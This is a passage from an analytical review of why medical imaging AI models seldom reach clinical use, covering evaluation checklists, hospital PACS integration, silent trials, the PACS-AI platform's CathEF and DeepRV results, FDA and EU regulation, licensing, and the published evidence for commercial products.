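| Internal test | 2 |
| Calibration check | 2 |
| AUROC above 0.80 on external data | 3 |
| Web calculator | 1 |

A model would score 11 if it were built from the old records of 600 patients at several hospitals and had an AUROC of 0.81, an internal test, a calibration plot and a web calculator. It could therefore pass as fit for clinical use without any external evaluation. A segmentation model usually reports Dice scores instead of an AUROC, so it loses five points and can score 11 at most. Neither the checklists nor the UPM score requires evidence that the model changes a treatment or helps a patient.

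van der Linden and colleagues chose the cut-off partly by looking at their own data. Among the survival studies, the median score was 73% on the checklist and 10 on the UPM, so the cut-off runs almost through the middle of the group and a small shift would change the result. Raising the UPM threshold from 10 to 11 would reduce the nine models to six. Some of the review's authors had also helped to develop models that passed, which is another reason to prefer a threshold fixed in advance.

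The total of 92 is also misleading because it includes 33 studies that only tested existing models, and the UPM score isn't designed to rate such studies. Without them, nine of 59 studies passed, or about 15%.

The low result for imaging is more robust. The median imaging study reported 57% of the checklist items and scored only 5 on the UPM, and at least three quarters scored 7 or less, so most would still fail under a somewhat more lenient threshold. Van der Linden and colleagues note that a model that failed isn't necessarily bad and may just need more testing. One model that passed, a network that distinguishes harmless bone islands from metastases on CT, had an AUROC of 0.99 on its developers' data and 0.96 and 0.95 on two external datasets, so poor accuracy is unlikely to be the reason if hospitals don't use it.

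Ease of use may also affect whether a model gets tested. In the review, eight of the 18 studies that developed survival models offered a web calculator or code, compared with three of the 37 imaging studies. Survival models in this field have also had many external evaluations, including one on 2,768 patients in Taiwan. But the original developers co-wrote several of these evaluations, including the Taiwanese one, so an active research network may explain the testing as much as the calculators do.

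### Hospitals also use models with serious flaws

If models were adopted on merit, those in use should look better than the rest. The best available test of this is the 56 models that Saelmans and colleagues found in clinical use, although only one of them, a deep network that grades breast density on mammograms, analyses images. Most of the others use patient records to predict events such as sepsis, death or admission to intensive care.

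Saelmans and colleagues also used PROBAST, and rated 32 of the 37 publications describing models in clinical use (86%) as having a high risk of bias. The figure for the COVID-19 papers was 89%. By this measure, the models in clinical use were hardly better than the COVID-19 models, which nobody should have used. Only 27% of the models in clinical use had an external evaluation.

The comparison is rough, and PROBAST may be too strict to show a difference. It rates most data from ordinary patient records as having a high risk of bias. Saelmans and colleagues dispute this because the models will be used on such data. Few studies pass in other reviews. In *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care*, none of the 15 rated studies had a low risk of bias. If nearly every study fails, the rating can't show whether hospitals choose the better models.

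"In clinical use" is also a loose description, because Saelmans and colleagues counted a model as implemented if it was available as a web application, whether or not doctors used it. Of the 56 models, 18 were available this way. Some assessment of effect existed for 38 of the models, but none was a pragmatic randomised trial (one done under everyday conditions). The results were often encouraging, but teams whose models made no difference may not have published theirs.

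Even so, the review suggests that hospitals don't choose models on quality alone. Saelmans and colleagues mention a model from the records software company Epic that many American hospitals were already using when it performed poorly in an external evaluation. Local organisation seems to matter a lot. Two hospital groups accounted for a quarter of the 56 models, and both had set up early teams of doctors, data scientists and hospital software specialists who met regularly to advance their models.

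That fits the friction explanation better than the merit one, although this kind of friction differs from a missing requirements file. These hospitals developed their own models and had the staff to put them into service. Lack of merit probably rules out most published models, but it does much less to explain which ones are used.

### Models that nobody planned to use

A sound model can also go unused because no decision depends on its output. *All models are wrong and yours are useless* (Markowetz, 2024) gives examples from the author's own laboratory, which helped divide colon cancer into subtypes. The papers were well cited, and the team designed tissue markers to make the subtypes easier to identify, but as far as Markowetz can tell, no clinic regularly uses them. Patients with some subtypes live longer than others, but the classification doesn't tell a doctor which treatment to give.

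Markowetz contrasts this with Predict Breast, an online tool that estimates how different treatments would affect survival after breast cancer surgery. It needs only information that almost every doctor has, such as the patient's age and the tumour's size, and people had used it 2.5 million times by early 2024. It never appeared in a high-impact journal, and major funders turned it down because they doubted it would be widely used. It does not read images, and the 2.5 million figure is for uses rather than patients, but the tool was clearly both useful and easy to use. The subtypes, by contrast, would not be useful even with a better interface.

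Markowetz also argues that a model designed for patients is useless unless people use it for patients. This is a good challenge to academics who count citations, but by this definition friction could never keep a useful model out of hospitals, and the network for bone islands would be useless.

*Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that in many studies translation was "never incorporated into the research pathway", even when the stated aim was to improve care. In these studies, the developers test the model on old data, publish, and stop. Deng and colleagues therefore think the common term "translational lag" is too generous, because it implies that the models are on their way into practice but late.

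They cite counts for each stage, which cover clinical machine learning and prediction models generally:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Papers on new prediction models by 2024 | Nearly 250,000 |
| External evaluation, among 10,462 algorithms in 220 reviews | Under 1% |
| Randomised trials of clinical machine learning in a 2024 review | 86 |
| Models in practice, from Saelmans and colleagues | 56 |

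The numbers fall steeply, but dividing 56 by 250,000 would be a mistake because the reviews looked for different things and Saelmans and colleagues covered only some kinds of prediction model. The figure of under 1% is also far below what most reviews of imaging AI report, possibly because many of the 220 reviews did not record external evaluations consistently.

Some independent evidence supports the view that the lack of use is more than a delay. Hameed and colleagues traced regression models whose papers had been in print for years, and outsiders had published tests of very few of them. If the models were merely delayed, more of them should have been tested by then.

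Deng and colleagues suggest practical reasons for stopping early. Researchers can test a model on existing data within a normal project. Shadow testing, in which the model runs on current patients while doctors don't act on its results, requires a hospital's cooperation and approval. Researchers also have little incentive to do it, since it may reveal that the model doesn't work. Many teams also choose what to predict according to the data they have. Varoquaux and Cheplygina found an example in cancer imaging. The share of AI papers about lung cancer rose sharply in 2016, around the time of the Kaggle lung contests. Doctors' need for lung models had presumably not jumped that year, since the share of general oncology papers about lung cancer stayed roughly constant.

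This argument is plausible, but it infers what researchers intended from where their studies stopped. Some teams may have planned a trial but failed to get the money. A survey of developers could distinguish these teams from those that never planned one, and would also show how many gave up because of practical obstacles.

### The case for exploratory work

A paper may be valuable for its method, or for what it teaches about a disease, even if its model is never used in patient care. Markowetz accepts this and asks only that papers state clearly when their main purpose is to generate a hypothesis or test a modelling idea.

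Papers that claim clinical promise can't be excused as exploratory, and exploratory work still has to produce reliable knowledge. The method papers examined in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* don't need to help patients, but they do need to show whether the new method is better than the old one, and a lead of 0.01 on 62 images is often not enough evidence. According to the paper's simulations, testing such a small gain convincingly would take at least eight times as many images as usual for classification and ten times as many for segmentation.

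Exploration should also produce many published failures. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a study of 410 heavily downloaded computer science papers, in which 97% of those that used a significance test reported a significant result. Either nearly every idea worked or the failures went unpublished. In medical imaging, a report that a promising method made no difference would save other groups from trying it, even though no hospital would install the model.

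## Connecting a model to hospital imaging systems

Doctors may have no way to use a model even after their hospital has got it running on a research computer and confirmed its accuracy on local scans. They look at scans in a viewer that gets its images from the PACS, and they work through a reading list that other hospital software keeps up to date, but most published models aren't connected to either.

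### One head CT, from scanner to report

Suppose a hospital has a model that outlines bleeding in the brain, and a patient comes to the emergency department after a fall. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* (Gupta, Erdal and colleagues, 2024) describes the route a scan normally takes and the points where a hospital can connect a model.

A doctor orders a head CT in the hospital's information system, and the patient appears on the scanner's worklist. The scanner sends the finished images to a router, a program that forwards DICOM files to the right systems, most importantly the PACS. The examination then appears on the radiologist's reading list.

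To give the model its own copy of the images, a program has to detect each new study (one examination with all its series), wait for the last image and choose the series that the model can read. It chooses using the DICOM header, which records details such as the type of scanner and the slice thickness. Hospitals name their series differently, so a selection rule that works in one hospital may pick the wrong series in another.

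After inference, the software has to turn the result into a DICOM object that the PACS can store. The usual types are:

| DICOM object | What it holds | What a clinician can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | A label for each voxel | Show the outline over the scan and edit it |
| RTSTRUCT | Contours | Plan radiotherapy |
| Structured report | Findings and measurements | Read the volume of the bleed, or copy it into a report |
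| Secondary capture | A flat picture | Look at it in almost any viewer, but not edit it |

Each object contains the patient's details and the identifier of the original study, so the PACS can file it next to the scan. The radiologist sees the outline over the images, then accepts, corrects or ignores it and dictates a report. A log should record the model version, the series it ran on, its output and what the radiologist did with that output.

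A typical research model reads a NIfTI file converted by hand and writes a mask, a grid of voxel labels, to a folder. It doesn't start automatically when a scan arrives or select which series to process. The mask doesn't identify the patient, so the hospital's image archive (PACS) can't file it and the radiologist never sees it. MHub.ai's containers solve the format problem by reading and writing DICOM, the standard hospital imaging format, but a person still has to put the scan in one folder and send the result on from another.

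Sometimes the most useful thing a model can do is change the order in which radiologists read scans. *Challenges of implementing computer-aided diagnostic models for neuroimages in a clinical setting* (Leming, Bron and colleagues, 2023) describes a model at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, that checked routine head CTs for brain bleeds and moved suspicious scans up the reading list. The median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19. Saving a segmentation mask to disk, however accurate, would not have shortened that time. The developers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer bleeds, since a false alarm only meant that a radiologist read a normal scan early. Leming and colleagues call this one of the few cases in which a hospital has built a diagnostic model for brain images into its workflow.

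Academic teams can rarely connect a model to a hospital's imaging systems alone. Thériault-Lauzier, Corbin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Responsible Framework for Applying Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images and Signals* that most clinical software is closed. Researchers therefore can't add a model to a hospital's viewer without the vendor's permission, and getting it often involves high fees and long negotiations. Writing a separate program for each model would cost too much. Hospitals are also wary of untested software on networks that hold patient records. Between 2016 and 2021, 374 ransomware attacks exposed the records of 42 million patients in the United States.

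The PACS can be an obstacle. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) write in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* that most of these archives allow data to move in only one direction. They want radiologists to be able to correct an AI result before anyone else sees it and to store the corrected version. Otherwise, referring doctors who open the PACS may misread AI output they haven't been trained to interpret.

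### Silent mode

Silent mode is another name for shadow testing, in which a model runs on current patients but their clinicians don't see its results. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists several other names, including silent trial and shadow evaluation. A silent trial tests the whole path that scans and results take through the hospital's systems, as well as the model. It can reveal that a routing rule picks the wrong series or that a result arrives after the radiologist has finished, problems that a test on hand-picked archive scans would probably miss.

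Hiding a model's predictions from clinicians during a trial also keeps the predictions from biasing the results. *The silent trial* gives the example of a model that predicts from ultrasound whether a swollen kidney is obstructed. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions, they might have operated more often on the kidneys that the model flagged, and the model would have looked more accurate for that reason alone. Surgery is still an imperfect measure of obstruction, because the decision to operate also depends on the surgeon's judgment and the patient's wishes.

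To run such a trial, a hospital needs enough suitable patients, people who can assess the model, somewhere to store the data, and a clinician willing to find the money and argue for the project. A small hospital may have none of these.

There is also little agreement on how to run silent trials, and no formal guidelines exist. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a worldwide review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found huge variation in how teams ran these trials and what they measured. Some teams reported technical scores of no clinical use, while others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. The summary doesn't give counts for these faults, but they mean that a hospital may learn very little from the fact that a model passed a silent trial.

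Even a good silent trial can't show whether doctors would act on the results or whether patients would benefit. *AI as an intervention* therefore suggests measuring an outcome closely related to the one that matters before running an expensive randomised trial.

### PACS-AI at six sites

PACS-AI is a free, open-source platform that provides most of what is needed to connect models to a hospital's imaging systems without sending scans outside the hospital. A control program checks the PACS about once a minute, reads the headers of new studies and copies the eligible ones to a local server. The hospital sets rules for which models run on each study. Each model is packaged in a container with a short file that lists its inputs and outputs. The results go back to the PACS as DICOM objects and appear in a web viewer, where clinicians can rate or correct them.

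Kadoury and colleagues report that the platform is installed at six hospitals, although their list includes an engineering school, Polytechnique Montréal. Only the Montreal Heart Institute and the Ottawa Heart Institute run it on current patients. The other four sites use it mainly on old scans and have no usage data.

The detailed figures come from Montreal, where three models analyzed coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of dye flowing through the heart's arteries. Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the models processed 413 studies in 607 jobs, each a single model's run on one study. Of these jobs, 515 (84.8%) finished. The other 92 all failed because the study contained no series of the type the model needed, so the platform rejected the job before inference. Every job with a suitable series returned a result, on average within about 20 seconds.

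That is a good technical record, but "finished" means only that a job produced some output. It's also unclear how the platform assigned the work, since running three models on all 413 studies would have made 1,239 jobs, about twice the reported number.

Clinicians looked at far fewer results than the models produced. The installation has 25 users, and 80% of them remain active. Over six months, the number of procedures in which someone consulted a result rose from roughly 50 to 110 a month. At the summer's rate of about 260 studies a month, 110 would be about two in five.

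Over the 13 weeks ending on 3 August, readers also gave 638 ratings, of which 498 (78.1%) were positive. These covered only 14.9% of the returned reports. If readers had rated every report, the approval rate could have been anything from 12% to 97%. Kadoury and colleagues say that clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so the true rate may well be higher than 78.1%. The ratings also cover every model on the platform, including some in silent mode, so they don't measure approval of the angiogram models alone.

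An audit of the platform's models found that the heart ultrasound packages wouldn't build properly because files were missing, including a component that recognises which view of the heart an image shows. Several other models had no weights, and one model's information sheet listed the wrong type of scan. The audit caught these problems before any of these models reached clinicians' screens. Only two models on the platform, CathEF and DeepRV, had completed a prospective deployment.

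### How accurate are CathEF and DeepRV?

CathEF estimates the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors normally measure it with an ultrasound scan, which often isn't available during an urgent angiogram. In 207 patients with a suspected or confirmed heart attack or unstable angina at the two heart institutes, CathEF had an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting an ejection fraction of 50% or less, and 0.90 for 40% or less. It did worse when the blockage was in the right coronary artery.

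By these scores, CathEF is good at detecting weak hearts, but its percentage estimates are less reliable. In the original study on archived angiograms, the estimates were off by 8.5 percentage points on average. The Hospitalist reports that they were within 5 points of the ultrasound value in 38% of studies and off by more than 15 points in 15.2%. If a patient's true value is 50%, an error of that size could make the heart look clearly weak or healthy.

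The prospective study also left out some of the patients who might gain most. Doctors can also measure the fraction during an angiogram by injecting extra dye into the heart. CathEF's appeal is that it avoids this extra dye, which is a particular worry in patients with poor kidney function. The study compared CathEF with the dye method, and its registry record on MedPath lists severely reduced kidney function among the reasons for exclusion.

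DeepRV grades the right ventricle, which pumps blood to the lungs, as normal or weak. In *Automated assessment of right ventricular systolic function from coronary angiograms* (2026), Fawzi, Menkovic and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.80 on archived angiograms from Montreal and 0.75 on angiograms from San Francisco. They then tested the model on heart attack patients having an emergency procedure in which a cardiologist opens the blocked artery and usually inserts a stent.

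| Angiogram | Patients | Weak right ventricle | Detected by DeepRV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 82 | 10 | 3 | 0.68 |
| After treatment | 100 | 13 | 5 | 0.83 |

Kadoury and colleagues describe DeepRV as fast enough to use during the procedure and quote only its AUROC of 0.83. It does return a result in about five seconds, but that score comes from images taken after the stents were placed. On the images available before stenting, when the result could still influence treatment, the AUROC was 0.68, and with only ten affected patients the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.86.

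DeepRV missed most of the affected patients at both stages. It used the threshold from its training data, at which it had detected 70.5% of weak right ventricles on archived angiograms, so a new threshold might help. Fawzi and colleagues recommend the model mainly for ruling out a weak right ventricle. However, 12.2% of all patients in this group had one, compared with 9.2% of those DeepRV classified as normal before treatment. That difference is hardly large enough for a doctor to skip the ultrasound.

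The hospital may not have needed a second model. When the team used CathEF's output to predict a weak right ventricle on the archived angiograms, it scored 0.807, almost the same as DeepRV. DeepRV was better only in patients whose left ventricle was also weak (0.759 against 0.661), and the two models together scored 0.833.

DeepRV also seemed to help people read angiograms. On 200 archived studies, three cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6% when they used it, and one medical student's rose from 43.5% to 64.0%. DeepRV alone scored 79.5%. Accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness here because 160 of the 200 patients had a normal right ventricle, so answering "normal" every time would have scored 80%. DeepRV was still more useful than that, since it found 70% of the weak ventricles.

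### Monitoring after installation

A model can become less accurate after installation, even though its weights stay the same, if the hospital buys a new scanner, changes how it takes images or starts to see different patients. Software can detect some of these changes immediately by comparing new images with those from earlier months. A fall in accuracy takes longer to detect because somebody has to supply the correct answers to compare with the model's. With CathEF, the hospital can't do this until patients have had an ultrasound.

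PACS-AI records the input, output, time, model version and clinician's reaction for every run. It also keeps an information sheet for each model that lists its accuracy by age, sex, ethnicity and image type. If accuracy for some group falls too far, the model has to pass another silent test, and if the problem remains, the hospital goes back to an earlier version. Kadoury and colleagues describe this procedure but don't report a case in which it caught a failing model.

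To avoid problems when a model is first installed, the developers now ship each model with ten benchmark examinations. A new installation has to reproduce the developers' predictions on these examinations. MHub.ai uses a stored test case in a similar way.

Commercial products aren't necessarily better monitored. Stogiannos and colleagues say vendors don't always check how their products perform after a sale. Research on this stage is so varied that the recent review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* set out to map the studies instead of combining their results.

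### What other platforms leave to the hospital

Hospitals can choose among several platforms. MONAI Deploy is open source and comes from a group of researchers, clinicians and companies. Kaapana is also open source and is built mainly for imaging research. Some companies sell platforms that run models from many vendors.

| Platform | What it supplies | What it leaves to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
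| MONAI Deploy | Tools to package models, run them and exchange data with hospital systems | Assembling the parts, and linking predictions to what happened to patients |
| Kaapana | Workflows, labelling tools, and training within or across hospitals | Linking predictions in live care to what happened to patients |
| PACS-AI | Routing, a viewer, silent mode, ratings and logs | Graphics cards, network connections, security, ethics and legal duties |
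| Aidoc aiOS, CARPL.ai, Blackford, deepcOS | Connections to hospital systems, many models, and monitoring | Relying on a vendor for changes to closed software |

Much of this comparison comes from Kadoury and colleagues, who naturally emphasise the features that PACS-AI has and the others lack. The open platforms are free to download, but the hospital has to provide the computers and staff. Whichever platform it uses, the hospital still has to find out whether each model works on its own patients.

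### Is infrastructure the main obstacle?

Kadoury and colleagues conclude that the "binding constraint is not model accuracy but infrastructure". In their experience, running the platform day to day was harder than the work on the models, and every site needed its own network connections and graphics cards with at least 48 GB of memory. Once CathEF was running in Montreal, adding DeepRV took only a change of configuration. Getting easy access to hospital images turned out to take a great deal of work. Robert Avram, the cardiologist who conceived the platform, had told Healio (2023) that CathEF would be easy to deploy with minimal changes to infrastructure, as long as the hospital had that access.

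But people who have built a platform are likely to see the lack of one as the main problem. Avram also helped develop both models and is a co-inventor on a pending patent for analysing angiograms automatically.

PACS-AI's own record is a better reason to doubt that infrastructure is all that holds models back. Although the platform is available, only one of the ten model families that Kadoury and colleagues list includes models that have completed a prospective deployment. Some of the rest were released without weights or other files. Others run but still need testing on new patients. Even TotalSegmentator, which many researchers use, has had no prospective test on the platform.

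The complaints also point to accuracy. These are the reasons that readers gave for the 140 negative ratings:

| Reason | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed an important finding | 41 |
| Disagreement with a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong series or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

More than half of the complaints (74) concern what the model found or measured. Only 33 concern speed or the wrong series or side, which better infrastructure might fix. So where the connection worked, unhappy readers mostly disagreed with the model's results.

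Somebody also thought each model on the platform was promising enough to install, so poor accuracy is probably less of a problem there than among published models in general.

Infrastructure is probably the main obstacle for a hospital that already has an accurate model and a clear use for it, as Geisinger did. There is little evidence on how often hospitals are in that position. Stogiannos and colleagues found few studies of infrastructure failures in radiology, and nobody seems to have compared similar hospitals with and without a platform.

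The Montreal team also didn't measure whether patients did better. Fawzi and colleagues describe a 69-year-old woman whose right coronary artery looked open after a heart attack, although DeepRV flagged her right ventricle as weak. Because she had disease in three vessels, her doctors held off treating that artery to discuss her case with surgeons and other specialists. Six hours later she deteriorated, and an ultrasound confirmed that the right ventricle was failing. DeepRV's warning was accurate and arrived in time, but the doctors had other reasons to wait, and one case can't show whether acting on the warning would have helped her.

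## From research model to authorised product

Even when a hospital can deliver a model's results to its doctors, the doctors may not be allowed to use those results in patient care. In the United States and the European Union, software is generally a medical device if its supplier intends it for diagnosing or treating patients, and the supplier then has duties that go well beyond publishing the model's weights.

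### What a manufacturer has to add

A research group that trains a network to outline bleeding on head CTs can release the weights with a note that they are for research only. A company that wants to sell the same weights to hospitals first has to state the intended use, meaning which patients and scans the software is for, who sees the result and what they do with it. One company might use the network to move suspected bleeds up the reading list, and another might use it to clear normal scans so that no radiologist has to read them. Even with identical weights, a missed bleed is far more dangerous in the second case, so the second company needs much stronger evidence.

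The company also has to document how it built and tested the software, and identify and reduce its risks. It needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for things like changing the code and handling complaints. After the first sale, it has to fix security holes, report serious incidents and keep the product working. Academic teams are rarely set up for this. Medical devices need active maintenance, which research software often lacks. One team of students in Munich, for example, struggled with MRI code that nobody actively maintained.

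*AI and machine learning in medical imaging* (Samala, Drukker and colleagues, 2024), a commentary with several authors from the US regulator, describes legal liability for AI errors as unresolved. Open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty, so a hospital that harms a patient with a downloaded model probably can't shift much of the liability to the model's developers.

Authorisation also makes it harder to fix poor local accuracy by retraining. A hospital can't retrain an authorised product and keep relying on the authorisation, which covers the version that the manufacturer tested. In the United States, manufacturers can get some planned changes authorised in advance, but this helps only if the manufacturer anticipated the change a hospital needs and is willing to make it.

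### Clearance in the United States

The US regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), it regulates only some of the AI used in health care as medical devices, but software that analyses medical images generally falls into that group. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes three routes to the market and counts the AI devices that took each one:

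| Route | Type of device | What the manufacturer has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similar to a device already on the market | That it is as safe and effective as that device | 1,553 |
| De Novo | New, with low to moderate risk | That it is safe and effective, with no earlier device for comparison | 40 |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 |

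More than 96% of the devices were authorised through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer compares its device with an existing one, called the predicate, which must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer submits tests to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Mesko writes that this route needs no new clinical trials. For imaging AI, the tests often use archived scans, and sometimes radiologists read the same cases with and without the software.

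The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and this chain can go back through several products. The FDA can therefore clear a product because it is about as good as a similar one, without evidence that either helps patients.

In October 2025, a firm called Rubrum Advising asked the FDA for a partial exemption from 510(k) for some radiology software. The FDA's (2025) notice of the request lists four types of software, including programs that detect disease and programs that reorder the reading list. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency was concerned about variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. It also rejected the idea that earlier clearances of similar devices make a review unnecessary. This seems right, given how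 differently models for the same task can perform at a new hospital.

### 1,614 devices, three quarters of them in radiology

The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI. Mesko counted 1,614 in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. Cardiology was second with 154. The first imaging device of this kind, which marked suspicious spots on mammograms, dates from 1998, according to Samala and colleagues. Annual authorisations grew much later, from 65 in 2018 to 335 in 2025. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the 181 from 2026 cover only about half the year, because the newest decision on the list is from 29 June.

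The total is approximate. IntuitionLabs quotes the FDA's warning that the list isn't comprehensive, and AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* explains that the FDA finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries or classifications, so a product described in other words may be missing. Each entry is a separate authorisation, so a product can appear again when its manufacturer gets a new version cleared. The radiology category also includes software that doesn't look for disease, such as programs that only remove noise from images or help staff acquire them.

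Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI or a large language model. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices and took comments until 19 October. Until it authorises one, a company that wants to sell a program for drafting radiology reports may have trouble finding a predicate, and would then need one of the two harder routes.

### CE marking in Europe

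In the European Union, a manufacturer has to show that its product meets the safety and performance requirements of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), but doesn't have to find a similar device. It can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. The European Commission describes four risk classes, from I (low) through IIa and IIb to III (high). Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or above, which requires a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that governments designate to inspect technical documents and quality systems.

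Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, counted the AI products for radiology that entered the European market each year. There were 44 in 2020, 24 in 2021, when the MDR took full effect, and 4 in 2022. They suggest that the fall was caused partly by stricter, more expensive certification and partly by investors losing interest in a crowded market. The counts can't show how much each contributed. Products certified under the older rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class and some other conditions.

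These rules may soon change, because the Commission proposed a reform in December 2025. According to a UK government memorandum, the reform would generally remove the five-year limit on certificates. Al-Faruque (2026), in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, reports that it would also change how software is classified and could delay when the EU's AI Act applies to medical devices. The European Parliament's health committee has approved an amended version, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The member states' governments also have to agree, so the existing rules still applied at the start of December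 2026.

### Software that a hospital makes itself

A European hospital can use software without a CE mark if it makes the software itself and meets the conditions in Article 5(5) of the MDR. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) explains them:

- The hospital makes and uses the software within one legal entity and doesn't transfer it to another.
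- The software meets the same general safety and performance requirements as a commercial product, and the hospital keeps documents to prove it.
- The hospital works under an appropriate quality management system.
- It can justify that no equivalent CE-marked product meets its patients' needs, or meets them well enough.
- It doesn't produce the software on an industrial scale.
- It publishes a declaration about the software, reviews experience from clinical use and corrects faults.

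"Making" here includes combining products into a new device or modifying an existing one. The guidance also covers products sold or released for research only. These are outside the regulation while people use them for research, but Article 5(5) applies once a hospital, as an institution, gives one a medical purpose. A surgical department that starts planning operations with a downloaded kidney model may therefore have made its hospital a manufacturer, even if nobody there wrote any of the code.

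The limit to one legal entity makes it hard for a good model to spread this way. Several hospitals under one organisation can use the same software, but independent hospitals can't. A hospital can share its results and written instructions for making the device with an independent hospital, which then has to do its own documentation and risk management.

The condition about equivalent products may cause even more trouble, because it gets harder to meet as companies certify more products. If a free research model is only as good as a CE-marked one, the hospital has no clinical reason to choose the research model, and the guidance rules out devices made purely to save or earn money. The exemption was written for unmet needs, and outlining common organs on CT is no longer an obvious example. A children's hospital might still justify its own model if the commercial products were designed for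 adults.

The guidance isn't legally binding, and individual countries can add restrictions. It may soon be out of date, since the Council of European Dentists (2025) commented on a draft revision in September 2025. Great Britain has a separate exemption for hospitals. Its regulator, the MHRA, updated its guidance in January 2026 and is still developing the policy.

Several of these conditions require information that many papers lack. A hospital has to know what the model is for, how well it performs and what happens when it fails. For a small hospital, though, the conditions may well be bureaucracy that keeps useful models from patients.

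### Permission from the owners

Using an authorised model still requires permission from the owners of its code, weights and training scans. These can have different owners and licences, and the strictest licence may determine what a hospital can do with the model.

Most of the repositories that Sounack and colleagues inspected had no licence. Ordinary copyright applies to such code, so outsiders can download it but generally have no right to copy or modify it. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, including sale, while a research-only licence rules out use in patient care.

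Non-commercial licences are harder to interpret. The common Creative Commons version forbids uses mainly intended for commercial advantage or payment. That clearly stops a company from selling the model. It's less clear whether it stops use by a public hospital that treats patients for free, or by a private one that bills them for the scan, and a cautious lawyer will probably refuse to approve either use. TotalSegmentator has a permissive licence for its main model, but some of its extra models have a separate licence that is free only for non-commercial users.

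Another type of licence, copyleft, allows clinical and commercial use but obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code under the same terms. A hospital that keeps the software in-house can usually accept this condition. A company that doesn't want competitors to see its code may build its own model instead.

A downloaded model may be subject to restrictions from its training data that its own licence doesn't mention. Many public collections of scans allow research but forbid commercial use, and patients or ethics committees may have agreed only to research. The law is unsettled on whether these limits also apply to weights trained on the scans. A developer who puts a permissive licence on the weights can't grant rights that the owners of the scans, or of any pre-trained weights the model started from, never gave. Companies can avoid the uncertainty by retraining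 on scans they have paid for, so even a commercial product developed directly from a published model may contain none of its weights.

With very little effort, developers could remove much of this doubt by stating separately what people may do with the code, the weights and the data. However, a permissive licence wouldn't make the model a medical device.

### What products have to show in public

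European manufacturers have to give clinical evidence to get their certificate, but that evidence isn't public. Hospitals mostly have to rely on journals. van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 100 CE-marked products from 54 companies and found none for 64 of them. Antonissen and colleagues, whose review is an update with the same title, repeated the search for 173 products from 90 companies that were on the market in March 2023. They sorted papers by what the study measured:

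| Highest level of published evidence | 100 products, 2020 | 173 products, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No papers | 64% | 34% |
| Feasibility or accuracy of the software alone | 18% | 35% |
| Effect on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |

Products tend to gain published papers the longer they are on the market. Of the 85 products in both reviews, 39% had at least one paper in 2020 and 81% had one three years later. But having at least one paper is a minimal standard, and 39% of the 173 products had only one to three.

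The bottom row is also weaker evidence than it appears. A study qualifies if it compares radiologists' accuracy with and without the software, which is useful but does not show that patients live longer. Among the newer papers, 57% measured the accuracy of the software alone, and only 16% were prospective.

Independent evidence is even scarcer. Antonissen and colleagues checked each paper's authors, funding and disclosures for links to the company that sells the product. They found no links in 116 of 237 papers in the first review (49%) and 188 of 421 papers added in the second (45%), a difference that could be due to chance. So companies had some part in more than half of the research on their own products. The results may still be correct, but companies have little reason to publish disappointing ones.

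Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reports much weaker evidence for devices on the American market. Of the 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, 12 had peer-reviewed publications, and 3 had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The difference from the European figures is probably due mostly to method. Lunde started from registered trials, while Antonissen and colleagues accepted any original study that named the product, including tests on old scans. Three is still a very small number, even though the American list also includes devices outside radiology and software, such as noise reduction, that nobody would expect to lower death rates.

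The European review ended before the publication of MASAI and PRAIM, two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening. Antonissen and colleagues regard both studies as strong real-world evidence, but note that few other areas of radiology have similar evidence.

A product without papers may still be good, since the notified body could have seen convincing unpublished tests, but a hospital has no way to check. With most research models, by contrast, a hospital can read the paper but can't get the model.

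### Where the products come from

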